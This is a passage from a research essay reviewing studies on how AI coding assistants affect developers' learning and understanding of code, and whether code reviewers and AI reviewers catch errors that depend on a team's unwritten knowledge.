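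The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They had to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and write code that fetched records and handled any that were missing. Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the developers a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and would write a complete solution if asked. Both groups had written instructions and could search the web. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could and said a quiz would follow.

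Neither group could use AI on the quiz, which had 14 questions on finding errors in code, reading code and understanding Trio's concepts. Developers who had used AI averaged about 50%, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations, which is fairly large. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average developer without AI would have beaten about 77% of those with it. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

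The gap was largest for debugging questions and smallest for code reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one for those with AI, and had to fix them alone. Many of those errors came from misunderstanding Trio. The researchers hadn't planned the breakdown by question type in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap. The overall result is more credible because it comes from a company that sells coding assistants and would presumably have preferred a different result.

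Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What the developers did | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
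| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The developers chose how to use the assistant, so the table can't show that asking for explanations caused the higher scores. More motivated developers may ask more questions, and one person can shift the average a lot in groups this small. But the split closely resembles the one between autonomous and dependent asking. The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the developers without AI and took no longer. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to the quiz score, so the benefit of working without AI probably doesn't come from the typing.

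### Understanding a program after making it

The developers' knowledge of Trio would be just as useful at another company, so it isn't tacit code knowledge. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came a little closer to testing that in *(Im)Paired Programming*, where they asked people about their own code. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. All the students had help from GPT-4.1. One group used it as a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other group used it as a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write the program themselves. The researchers didn't tell the students that there would be questions afterwards.

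Each student then answered 12 questions about their own program, seeing only the code snippets in the questions. Some questions tested recall, such as which functions the program contained. Others asked what a piece of code was for, or how changing it would affect the game. Students who used the agent had built more accurate games in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on these questions.

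Balepur and colleagues then gave all the students 20 minutes to extend their own games, for example by adding a reset button and a new way to win, with help only from the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. This comparison is less reliable than the main one, because the agent had affected how good the first versions were. A manager who looked only at the finished extensions would have seen little sign that one group understood its code much less well.

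Most of the agent's users made little effort to understand what it did. In 79% of their prompts, they copied the task's requirements. Those who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions about their code, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes automatically. The file-by-file group had also known more about web programming beforehand, yet they still scored below the average of the students who wrote their own code. This suggests that reading an agent's changes may not teach as much as writing them. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged only 64%. This doesn't fit the Trio results, but they may have asked because they were already confused.

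Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested whether a gap in learning measured minutes after the work closes as people forget the details. They had 55 students early in a computer science degree solve three short problems in C, using either ChatGPT-4.5 or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT users' code scored 89% and the other group's 69%. But on ten questions about the work, the ChatGPT users averaged 41% and the others 53%. Two days later, the averages were 39% and 52%. The ChatGPT users had therefore learned less in the first place, rather than forgotten faster. By then, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 1 of the other 26.

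The ChatGPT users had also spent only 16 minutes on the problems, compared with 24 for the others, and the shorter time may explain some of the gap. Time can't fully explain such gaps, though, because the two groups in the Trio experiment took about equally long.

### Working in unfamiliar code

Developers at work mostly change programs that other people wrote. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students part of a sports-analytics website, 3,818 lines of unfamiliar code. Each student spent up to half an hour adding a feature without AI, then up to another half hour adding a similar one with GitHub Copilot. The students used a later version of Copilot than Welter and colleagues did, and could ask it questions.

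With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the feature in half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 automated tests, compared with 4.2 without it. After each feature, they answered questions about the codebase, such as how the website would behave if somebody removed a certain block of code. They averaged 48% after working with Copilot and 52% after working without it.

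A four-point difference means very little in such a small study, which could have missed a real loss or gain. Everyone used Copilot second. Already knowing the codebase a little could have raised their second score, and tiredness could have lowered it. The students got much more done with Copilot but showed no sign of understanding more. One who passed 11 of the tests complained that Copilot supplied whole functions without discussing the changes, "which made me feel out of the loop".

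After using Copilot, the students who understood the codebase best were those who had gone back 4.7 times as often as the rest to look at code they had just written. The others spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for those who understood more. Students who are good at reading code may also be more inclined to check it, so the checking didn't necessarily produce the understanding.

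Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a developer joining a team, but it involved no team. The students could, in principle, have worked out every answer by reading the code.

### Where AI helped people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI can increase learning. They gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI and gave them ChatGPT running GPT-4o, the same model as in the Trio experiment. About 70% of that group used it.

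Immediately afterwards, everyone took a test without AI. The students who had been free to use AI earlier scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later, they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead. The essays they wrote that day without AI also got somewhat higher marks from graders.

The gain a week later is less certain than the first one, because a gap at least that large would turn up about 7 times in 100 even if AI made no difference. The problem with the first test is that more students in the AI group broke the rules, for instance by looking things up. Leaving out those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. But nobody broke the rules in the second test, and the result is in line with the average gain of 0.19 standard deviations that Contractor and Reyes found in their review of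 14 other experiments on AI and learning. The losses in the programming experiments are therefore not typical of AI and learning.

Access to AI didn't change how long the students worked, but those with it spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. In their conversations with ChatGPT, 61% of the users worked with it, mainly by having it explain things, 9% had it do the work, and most of the rest did both. The few who had it do the work handed in much better essays on the first day, but a week later they had no advantage on either the test or the essay. These students, too, had chosen how to use AI.

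There is also some evidence that workers learn from an AI assistant's suggestions on the job. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, mentions a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of a call centre whose AI assistant sometimes broke down. During these outages, workers who had been using the assistant still handled customers' chats faster than they had before they got it.

### Who does the thinking

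In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) distinguishes between using skills people already have and forming new ones. This offers a way to think about why the same model would help students learn about gene editing but leave developers knowing less about Trio. The same person can be doing either, depending on the subject. A developer who has looked after the shop's payment code for years uses existing knowledge when they change it, but has to form new knowledge when they move to the delivery code.

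Let *K*₀ be what somebody can do without help before a period of using AI, and *K*₁ what they can do without help afterwards. What they have learned is the difference:

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

The work they produce with AI is a separate quantity, *Y*, which can rise while Δ*K* is zero or negative. Fan's "stock–formation gap" is that the large datasets on AI use, which cover millions of conversations, record *Y* but not Δ*K*. Experiments measure Δ*K*, but for about a thousand people at most. Figures on how much code Claude writes at Anthropic, for example, don't show whether the engineers understand more or less than they used to. Output may even be misleading. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports an experiment with a game scored in discs, in which the people who did best with AI's help tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among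 97 people).

Fan thinks that whether Δ*K* is positive or negative in an experiment depends on how much of the thinking people do themselves. The assistant's setup influences this but doesn't determine it, since people can click through hints without thinking or carefully check an answer they could have simply accepted.

The strongest evidence comes from randomised experiments. Fan describes one by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. A standard GPT-4 chatbot improved students' results in maths practice by 48%, but in a later exam without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice results even more, and the students who used it did not do detectably worse in the exam.

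Nobody has randomised how much thinking people do, so the evidence on that is weaker. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 people. Some participants had GPT-5's help with a series of fraction or reading problems until the researchers removed it without warning. In the larger and better controlled of the two fractions experiments, people who had used AI solved 71% of the last problems, compared with 77% for the others. Most of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and that group solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had been about equally good at the start.

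The people who had asked for answers also skipped more problems. A developer who is used to instant answers might similarly give up sooner on a puzzling piece of code. But these experiments took about 15 minutes and tested people right after they lost the assistant, so some may have skipped problems just because they were annoyed at losing it.

Doing more of the thinking isn't always better. Fan describes an experiment in which 329 students were far more likely to revise their work when told what to change than when asked questions meant to make them reflect. A newcomer to a codebase may likewise know too little to use a hint.

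Fan's account fits the contrast between the Trio and gene-editing experiments quite well. Shen and Tamkin asked developers to finish quickly and paid them the same whatever they learned. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, gave them a fixed amount of time, and entered them in a lottery with a ticket for every correct answer. Most of the students who used ChatGPT treated it as a tutor. A developer's normal working day is closer to the Trio experiment, because the developer has a task to finish and usually gets no reward for understanding it. A new employee given a week to get to know the code is in much the same position as the students.

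### Effects over years

None of the programming experiments followed people for more than two days, so they don't show whether a small loss fades or builds up over time. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs of it in how people practised: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick corrections followed by another try.

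After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users who showed these signs more strongly improved more slowly. Each additional standard deviation went with about 18 fewer points of rating growth, or roughly 6% of the average gain. There was no clear link among users who had reached the major international contests, which ban AI. Among users who had joined the site since AI tools became available and reached the university contest, those whose practice had shifted most towards this style were in higher-scoring teams, although this could be chance. Yao suggests that the contestants used AI to practise better, while many others let it replace their practice.

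That is plausible, but the signs may not point to AI use. Somebody who usually solves problems at the first attempt might be choosing easy ones, and changes in how people practised didn't closely match the release of Copilot or ChatGPT. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) has a clearer comparison, though in maths. On a commercial learning platform, over eleven quarters following ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. According to Fan, their later scores fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones, where they could presumably still use AI.

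### An assistant or a colleague

The third premise compares an assistant with a colleague, but these studies compare AI with no AI or, in Balepur and colleagues' case, with a less helpful kind of AI. Shen and Tamkin leave the comparison with human help to future research. They suspect that developers without AI learned more because they had to solve their own errors, but a helpful colleague would have spared them some of those errors too. Part of the 17-point gap in quiz scores may therefore come from getting help at all, whether from AI or a person. Welter and colleagues did compare student pairs with Copilot users, and found no significant difference in how often the two groups came to understand something.

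The experiments also did not test tacit knowledge. Trio's documentation is public, and the students' games had no customers, past incidents or former developers, so a colleague would have had no special knowledge of them. The sports website presumably had a history, but Qiao and colleagues asked only about the code. No experiment has tested whether developers learn the unwritten reasons behind a team's code better from a colleague or from an assistant.

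Researchers could test this in a company with a few willing teams. They could randomly send newcomers' questions either to long-serving developers or to an agent with full access to the team's records, then quiz the newcomers a month later on facts that only those developers had known.

The models in these experiments are also out of date. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are all far weaker than the best current models, and today's agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled developer a day or more. Stronger models would have made little difference to the Trio tasks, which GPT-4o could already solve completely. They matter much more at work, where developers can now hand over whole changes that they once had to put together from an assistant's suggestions. Developers then get stuck less often and have fewer reasons to find out how the code works, which is why Shen and Tamkin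 expect agents to reduce learning further.

But stronger models also explain code better. The assistant in the Trio experiment could see only one short program, whereas a current agent can read an entire codebase and its history and answer as many follow-up questions as the developer asks. Colleagues don't set a very high standard, since only about half of the review comments at the online retailer gave any reasons. A developer who wants to understand why the shop waits ten seconds for the bank might well learn more from an agent than from a busy colleague, if the reason is recorded.

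If nobody recorded the late payments, the premise holds for that fact whatever the experiments show, because only the colleague can pass it on. If the incident left records, what the developer learns depends largely on what they ask for. An agent told to fix the timeouts might find the old complaints and refunds, infer that the bank sometimes completes payments late, and write a change that handles late payments correctly. A developer who approves that change without asking about it would be no better prepared for the next change.

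## What a reviewer must know to find errors in AI-written code

The argument's fourth premise is that reviewers need tacit code knowledge to catch some of the errors in AI-written code. The retry that charges customers twice is one such error, so the premise is true as worded. How much it matters depends on how common such errors are and how much the knowledge helps reviewers catch them.

### The steps of a review

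A reviewer has to work out what a change is for, read it, predict its effects on the rest of the system, and decide whether to approve it. Reviewers often go back and forth between these steps, but each step draws on different knowledge.

Reviewers can find it hard to work out why a change was made. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched 17 Microsoft employees review code and later surveyed 873 programmers. Understanding the change was the main difficulty, and one senior developer said the hardest part was "understanding the reason of the change". Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, still describe missing reasons and context as reviewers' main challenge. The shop's pull request might be titled "Retry payments after a timeout". A reviewer can learn from that title what the code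 does, but not that the shop actually needs to find out what happened to the first payment.

Reading the change means checking that the code does what its author intended. For the retry, the reviewer would check that it stops after a few attempts and shows the customer a sensible message if they all fail. General programming skill is usually enough for this.

Predicting the effects is harder because a pull request shows only the lines that changed, and the problem may occur elsewhere. The reviewer can search the codebase for other code that sends payments, or have an assistant do it. But the retry goes wrong inside the bank's systems, which neither the reviewer nor the assistant can inspect.

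Reviewers are rarely certain when they decide whether to approve a change, so they have to judge whether a remaining doubt justifies delaying it. This is easier if they can name the problem, as the colleague who remembers the late payments could.

### Errors and the knowledge needed to see them

Suppose the agent's retry contained three errors. A reviewer would need different knowledge to notice each of them:

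| Knowledge needed | Error in the retry | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the change itself | The code should try three times but tries four, because it starts counting at zero | Any careful programmer |
| Knowledge of a library | The code sets the timeout to 10, meaning ten seconds, but the payment library counts in milliseconds | Anyone who knows the library or looks it up |
| Tacit code knowledge | The code sends a second request while the bank may still be completing the first | Someone who knows that this bank completes payments late |

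Some errors fall between these groups. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested whether coding agents can repair faulty pull requests. In one planted error, a function was renamed in one place while other code still used the old name. Everything needed to spot this is in the codebase, but a reviewer who reads only the changed lines could miss it. Other planted errors broke a project's own rules, for example by printing messages to the screen from code that runs in the background. If the team hasn't written the rule down, spotting the error takes tacit code knowledge.

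An error's group therefore depends on both the error and the team's records. AI reviewers also depend on the information they are given. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer found every textbook error, but its success rate on errors that required specialist knowledge ranged from 0% to 100%.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of real errors needs tacit code knowledge to find. Bacchelli and Bird found that only 14% of 570 review comments from Microsoft were about defects, and most of those were simple logic errors, such as a forgotten special case. This could mean that most errors are simple, or that reviewers mostly find the simple ones. Bacchelli and Bird favour the second explanation. The programmers they surveyed said that finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and some interviewees admitted that they look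 only for "obvious bugs" in other people's code.

### Whether reviewers who know the code find more

Programmers believe that familiarity with the code helps reviewers. In the Microsoft survey, 91% said that reviewing unfamiliar files takes longer, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback. They described that feedback as deeper and more likely to pick up subtle defects. These answers may be biased, because people who have spent years learning a codebase have an obvious reason to think their knowledge matters.

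Older research on what reviewers found supports the same conclusion. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes work by Porter and colleagues in which reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found. According to *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024), another study found more defects in parts of a program whose reviewers had little experience of either writing or reviewing code. However, expertise is a broad term in these studies and may mean general skill more than knowledge of one codebase.

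Studies that separate the two disagree. In *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, Turzo and Bosu (2023) contrast their results with those of an earlier Microsoft study that Bosu worked on. At Microsoft, people who had already changed or reviewed a file were more likely to make useful comments on it. A comment counted as useful, roughly, if the code's author acknowledged it or acted on it. About a third of the comments from people reviewing a file for the first time were useful, compared with about two thirds of those from people who had reviewed it before.

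Turzo and Bosu classified 2,500 review comments from Nova, a large open-source project, and found no significant link between knowing a file and making useful comments on it. But reviewers who had contributed more code to the project as a whole made more useful comments and raised fewer false alarms. This could equally reflect knowledge of the project or general skill. Their model also explained very little of the variation in usefulness.

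Useful comments aren't always about errors, and counting them leaves out the errors that nobody mentioned. Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, looked for those missed errors at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. For each bug fix, an algorithm found the lines that the fix had removed or replaced and identified the earlier change that had last touched them as the source of the bug. If reviewers had approved that change, the researchers counted the review as having missed a bug.

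By this measure, 54% of 28,127 reviews missed a bug. The true figure is probably lower. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, 9% of the changes the algorithm flagged as causing bugs had altered only comments, blank lines or formatting. The researchers also had to treat every entry in Mozilla's bug tracker as a bug, although some were requests for new features.

Reviewers who had completed more reviews overall missed fewer bugs, and those with longer queues of waiting reviews missed more. Experience reviewing the particular part of the program showed no clear benefit. In two of the four datasets it overlapped too much with other measures to be tested separately, in a third it added nothing, and in the fourth, Firefox on Android, it was associated with slightly more missed bugs. These models also left most of the variation unexplained.

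*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) reports a result that fits the premise even less well. In the project that develops the Chromium OS operating system, reviewers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a security flaw. This may be because teams send their riskiest changes to their most experienced people, who then miss more flaws because they face harder ones. The same practice could hide a benefit of familiarity at Mozilla.

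These results make it doubtful that merely having seen a file before helps reviewers catch far more errors. The results are weaker evidence about tacit code knowledge, because counts of past reviews and edits measure it poorly. Someone may have approved a hundred changes to the payment code without hearing about the late payments. The studies also count all errors together, so a large advantage in spotting a few of them could easily disappear in the average.

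### What changes when an agent writes the code

The studies at Microsoft, Mozilla and Nova mostly concern code that people wrote. Agarwal and colleagues give the most detailed account of how AI authorship might affect review, a theory based on developers' online arguments. They used AI models to label passages in 3,100 documents, then worked out by hand how the developers' claims fit together. The theory has 26 factors, such as how closely people read a change, and 67 relationships between them.

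One of these factors is that AI-written code looks plausible. It is usually tidy and follows common conventions, and one developer warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". According to the theory, reviewers therefore read such code less closely and find fewer errors. Distrust of AI has the opposite effect in the theory, because it makes reviewers read the code more closely, which takes longer but catches more errors. Seeing an agent give different answers to the same request can increase this distrust.

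Reviewers of AI-written code may also be unable to find out the intent behind it. A person who writes a retry has a reason for writing it that way, and a reviewer can ask about it. Bacchelli and Bird reported that reviewers at Microsoft talked to the author in person 20–40% of the time. When an agent wrote the change, the reviewer can ask the developer who assigned the task, but that developer may know only that the tests passed. The agent can also explain its choice, but only from the information it has. According to the theory, having to reconstruct the intent makes reviews slower, less effective and more tiresome.

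However, if a team keeps the instructions it gave the AI agent, reviewers can read what the developer wanted, which people who write code by hand often don't record. A reviewer who reads the instruction "make payments more reliable" might ask whether code that could send a payment twice meets that goal.

The theory also covers the growing load on reviewers. Agents produce code faster than people can read it, so reviewers skim, lose motivation, or spend more of their working day reviewing. Under that load, even reviewers with the right knowledge can miss errors. For example, the colleague who remembers the late payments could review the retry as the thirtieth pull request of the day and approve it before connecting the two.

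Developers learn how a codebase works partly by reviewing changes to it, so those who skim learn less. The team's comprehension debt can then grow, which makes the next review harder to do well and more likely to be skimmed. Developers who write less code also get less of the practice that reviewing depends on. This is consistent with the Trio experiment, in which developers who had used AI scored poorly on debugging.

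When there is too much code to read line by line, even careful reviewers may concentrate on the overall design and on whether the result works. One developer described this as "tasting the dish" instead of reviewing the recipe. The team then understands less and less of the code.

This loop could weaken reviewers even if developers asked their colleagues as many questions as ever, so it is a separate cause of the loss that the five premises describe. The loop and the drop in questions to colleagues could also make each other worse. A developer who has neither asked anyone about the payment code nor read it carefully has missed both chances to learn about it.

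Agarwal and colleagues say their theory is proposed and has not been validated. People who write about AI online include many enthusiastic early users and companies with something to sell, and an AI model may have written some of the posts. The theory also allows the loop to run the other way, with careful reviews producing better reviewers. It can't predict whether reviews will get better or worse until somebody measures how strong these opposing effects are.

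### Experiments on reviewing AI-written code

Researchers could test the premise directly by planting errors in AI-written changes to a real codebase, including some that only the team's long-serving developers could recognise, and comparing what different reviewers find. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Existing experiments mostly test how people react when they believe AI wrote the code.

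An experiment by Singh and colleagues comes closest to testing what reviewers need to know. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 385 developers in this experiment decided whether to accept a proposed code revision, which was sometimes wrong. Telling them that AI, rather than a person, had written the revision had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. But they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This suggests that reviewers miss errors mainly because the code is hard to follow, and less because of who they think wrote it.

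In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they read code. People had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers labelled some parts as the work of an invented AI tool. Participants looked at the same code for longer when it had this label, by up to 60% for the more complex parts, but their eye movements were no more thorough. When the label included the instructions supposedly given to the AI, 14 participants used them in their review, either as background or to check the code against. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't record who found them.

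Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026, *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*) had 111 students and 14 professionals choose between two fixes for each of four real security flaws. AI had written every fix. After each choice, the researchers told participants, falsely, that a person had written one of the two, and let them choose again. Some switched to that fix, but most ignored the information.

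Apart from correctness, participants in this experiment preferred fixes that clearly explained how they solved the problem. This is sensible, but an agent could clearly explain why a retry helps with timeouts without mentioning the bank. The experiment tested which fixes people preferred, not whether they could find errors, and all the fixes had passed the relevant tests.

Reviewers also say they are wary of AI-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 65% said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving them. If some doubt remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

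When asked what would be enough evidence to approve a change, 55% of respondents to the same survey chose reasoning through the critical cases themselves if AI had written the change, compared with 29% if a person had. They also relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes. This extra caution may fall short because reviewers can reason only through the cases they think of. A suspicious reviewer who has never heard of the late payments could spend an hour on the retry, work through every case that comes to mind, and still approve it.

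If anything, reviewers spend more effort on AI-written code when they know AI wrote it and have the time, so the evidence doesn't suggest that they simply approve it without checking. That effort should help most with errors visible in the change, and least with errors that depend on something the reviewer has never been told.

### How much of agents' work people review

Everyone in an experiment reads the code, but developers at work may not read it at all. Agarwal and colleagues found a fall in unreviewed agent-written pull requests on GitHub, which suggests that this problem has shrunk. Developers may have been careless when the tools were new and then become more careful.

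Agarwal and colleagues also point to a less reassuring study by Yu and colleagues, who followed individual reviewers over time and found that they approved more of the agents' changes and commented on fewer. Both results can be true, because a team may review nearly every change while looking at each one less closely.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. It counted a change as reviewed only if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it. By this stricter measure, the review rate for pull requests with detectable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for the others. Among the heaviest users of agents, the rate fell below 30%.

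Reviewers also commented less. By June 2026, they wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use. For pull requests without detectable AI use, the figure was 46%. Some of those probably contained AI-written code too, but the drop would also be expected if agents had increased reviewers' workload and left them less attention for everyone's code. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code had become longer or needed less correction.

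*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for signs that more errors were getting through at a company that had told its developers to double their output. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug-fix pull request within a week of merging an AI-written one than within a week of merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open one that added a feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with bug fixes.

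This result counts against the idea that AI-written code is leading to many quick fixes. But the study counted only fixes by the same developer within 7 or 14 days, and its method couldn't establish whether a fix concerned the code in the earlier pull request. It would probably miss the double charge, because that error happens only when the bank is late, customers may take weeks to notice it, and someone else may well fix it.

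### How much lost knowledge would cost

The premise could be true and still make little difference to a team's overall results, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 30% of the errors that reach a team's reviewers need tacit code knowledge to catch. Reviewers catch 50% of these errors if they have the relevant knowledge and 10% if they don't. They catch 60% of the other errors. The share of reviewers who have the relevant knowledge then falls from 70% to 40%, perhaps because a few long-serving developers left before anyone had asked them much.

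The share of these errors that reviewers catch was 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%. It falls to 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. For every 1,000 errors, the results are:

| Errors caught | When 70% of reviewers have the knowledge | When 40% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 300 that need tacit code knowledge | 114 (38%) | 78 (26%) |
| Of the 700 others | 420 (60%) | 420 (60%) |
| Of all 1,000 | 534 (53.4%) | 498 (49.8%) |

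The team now catches almost a third fewer of the errors that reviewers need tacit code knowledge to find, but its overall catch rate has fallen by only 3.6 percentage points, a drop that a manager could easily attribute to chance.

The overall drop is small because it is the product of three fractions: the share of errors that need the knowledge (0.3), how much the knowledge raises the chance of catching them (0.4), and the fall in the share of reviewers who have it (0.3). If any of these is close to zero, the overall drop is too. For example, if only 5% of errors needed tacit code knowledge, the drop would be 0.6 percentage points. Research has not established any of the three values.

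Greater volume could easily do more harm than the loss of knowledge. In the example, that loss raises missed errors from 466 to 502. If the reviewers had kept all their knowledge but agents had produced 10% more errors of every kind, the reviewers would have missed about 513.

However, counting missed errors gives equal weight to one that charges a customer twice and one that misspells a button label. If each missed error that takes tacit code knowledge to find cost the company five times as much as any other, the total cost of missed errors would rise by about 15%, while their number would rise by less than 8%.

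The knowledge could also become more important as agents improve. Before review, better agents and tests will probably remove many of the errors that are visible in the code. If all 300 errors that take tacit code knowledge to find still reached reviewers, but only 100 of the other 700 did, the same loss of knowledge would lower the overall catch rate from 43.5% to 34.5%. The shop's customers would encounter far fewer errors than before, but most of the remaining ones would be like the double charge.

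## What could make up for fewer questions to colleagues

The argument's last premise is that nothing else makes up for the tacit code knowledge that developers lose by asking colleagues less. This premise is false if teams can spread that knowledge in other ways or catch the errors without it.

### Letting AI review the code

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed change, comments on it and often gives a verdict. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. All but 1% had experience of AI review, and most thought it had made their own reviews better and faster. But 54% said the AI's comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 32% said its feedback was wrong that often because it lacked unwritten knowledge of the project.

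Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured how often AI reviewers approve bad changes. They took 90 changes that coding agents had written for Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed a well-known benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, nearly all because they failed a stricter set of tests. Three Claude models reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models were given a description of the problem and all the code. They could run their own tests but had no internet access.

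| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Opus rejected only 2 of 35 good changes at each setting. If one in six submitted changes were wrong, about 91% of the changes Opus accepted at high effort would be correct, compared with 83% of all those submitted. That is a useful gain for an average of 12 cents a review, but Shen and colleagues conclude that such a reviewer should complement tests rather than replace them.

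However, the stricter tests may have checked for behaviour that the problem descriptions did not require. A Claude model later compared the two and classified the tested behaviour as required in only 6 of the 55 cases and not required in 32. At high effort, Opus accepted 1 of the 6 wrong changes where the behaviour was required and 17 of the 32 where it was not. The numbers are small and no person checked the classifications, but the results suggest that AI reviewers are much better at enforcing a requirement when it is written down.

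Reviewers also sometimes noticed a problem but accepted the change anyway. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the reviewer's comments described the defect that made it wrong. An AI reviewer at the shop might comment that a slow bank could charge a customer twice, then approve the retry because nothing in the code suggests that this bank is slow. The comment would still help if someone read it and asked a colleague whether this ever happens.

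Results for AI code review vary a lot with what researchers count as a success. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) found that eight models raised only 15–31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised in 350 pull requests, and that they did worse when given more of the surrounding code. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) cite other tests in which single AI tools found 20% to 77% of issues.

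Yang and colleagues' own figure is far lower. Three coding agents found only 1.3–3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised about changes to instruction files, which contain a team's standing instructions to its agents. People often asked whether something was missing, out of date or needed at all. Yang and colleagues argue that missing context can't explain the result, because the agents had the whole codebase. But a maintainer who knows that a rule is out of date may never have written that down, and they mention background knowledge that exists only in developers' heads.

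An AI reviewer could make up for the increase in missed errors by catching a small share of the errors that people miss. In the invented example with 1,000 errors, the loss of tacit code knowledge raised missed errors from 466 to 502. A new AI reviewer would have to catch 36 of those 502, about 7%, to bring the total back to 466. To make up for the loss among errors that take tacit code knowledge to find, it would have to catch 36 of the 222 that people missed, about 16%. Current models can very probably catch 7% of all missed errors, but nobody has measured whether they can catch 16% of those that take tacit code knowledge to find.

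A good AI reviewer might well have stopped the double charge, because resending payments is a well-known danger. The team could make this more likely by instructing the reviewer to reject any repeated payment request that the bank can't recognise as a repeat. Nobody would then need to remember the incident. An AI reviewer would still miss errors that depend on an unrecorded fact and break no general rule. For example, if the bank silently drops refunds sent on the last day of the month and nobody has written this down, the reviewer has no reason to suspect it.

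Even when an AI reviewer catches an error, the team may learn little from it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that over 95% of AI agents' comments were about improving code or finding defects, while human reviewers also commented to understand changes and share knowledge.

### Writing the knowledge down

One sentence about the late payments, in a place where the agent would read it, could have prevented the faulty retry before review. Software teams have a format for such lessons, the architecture decision record, a short document that gives a decision's context, the decision itself, its status and its consequences, according to *Record Sufficiency* (2026). Teams keep old records even after a new decision replaces them. The shop's record might state that the bank sometimes completes payments late, that the software must therefore check with the bank before resending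 one, and that some customers will wait longer as a result.

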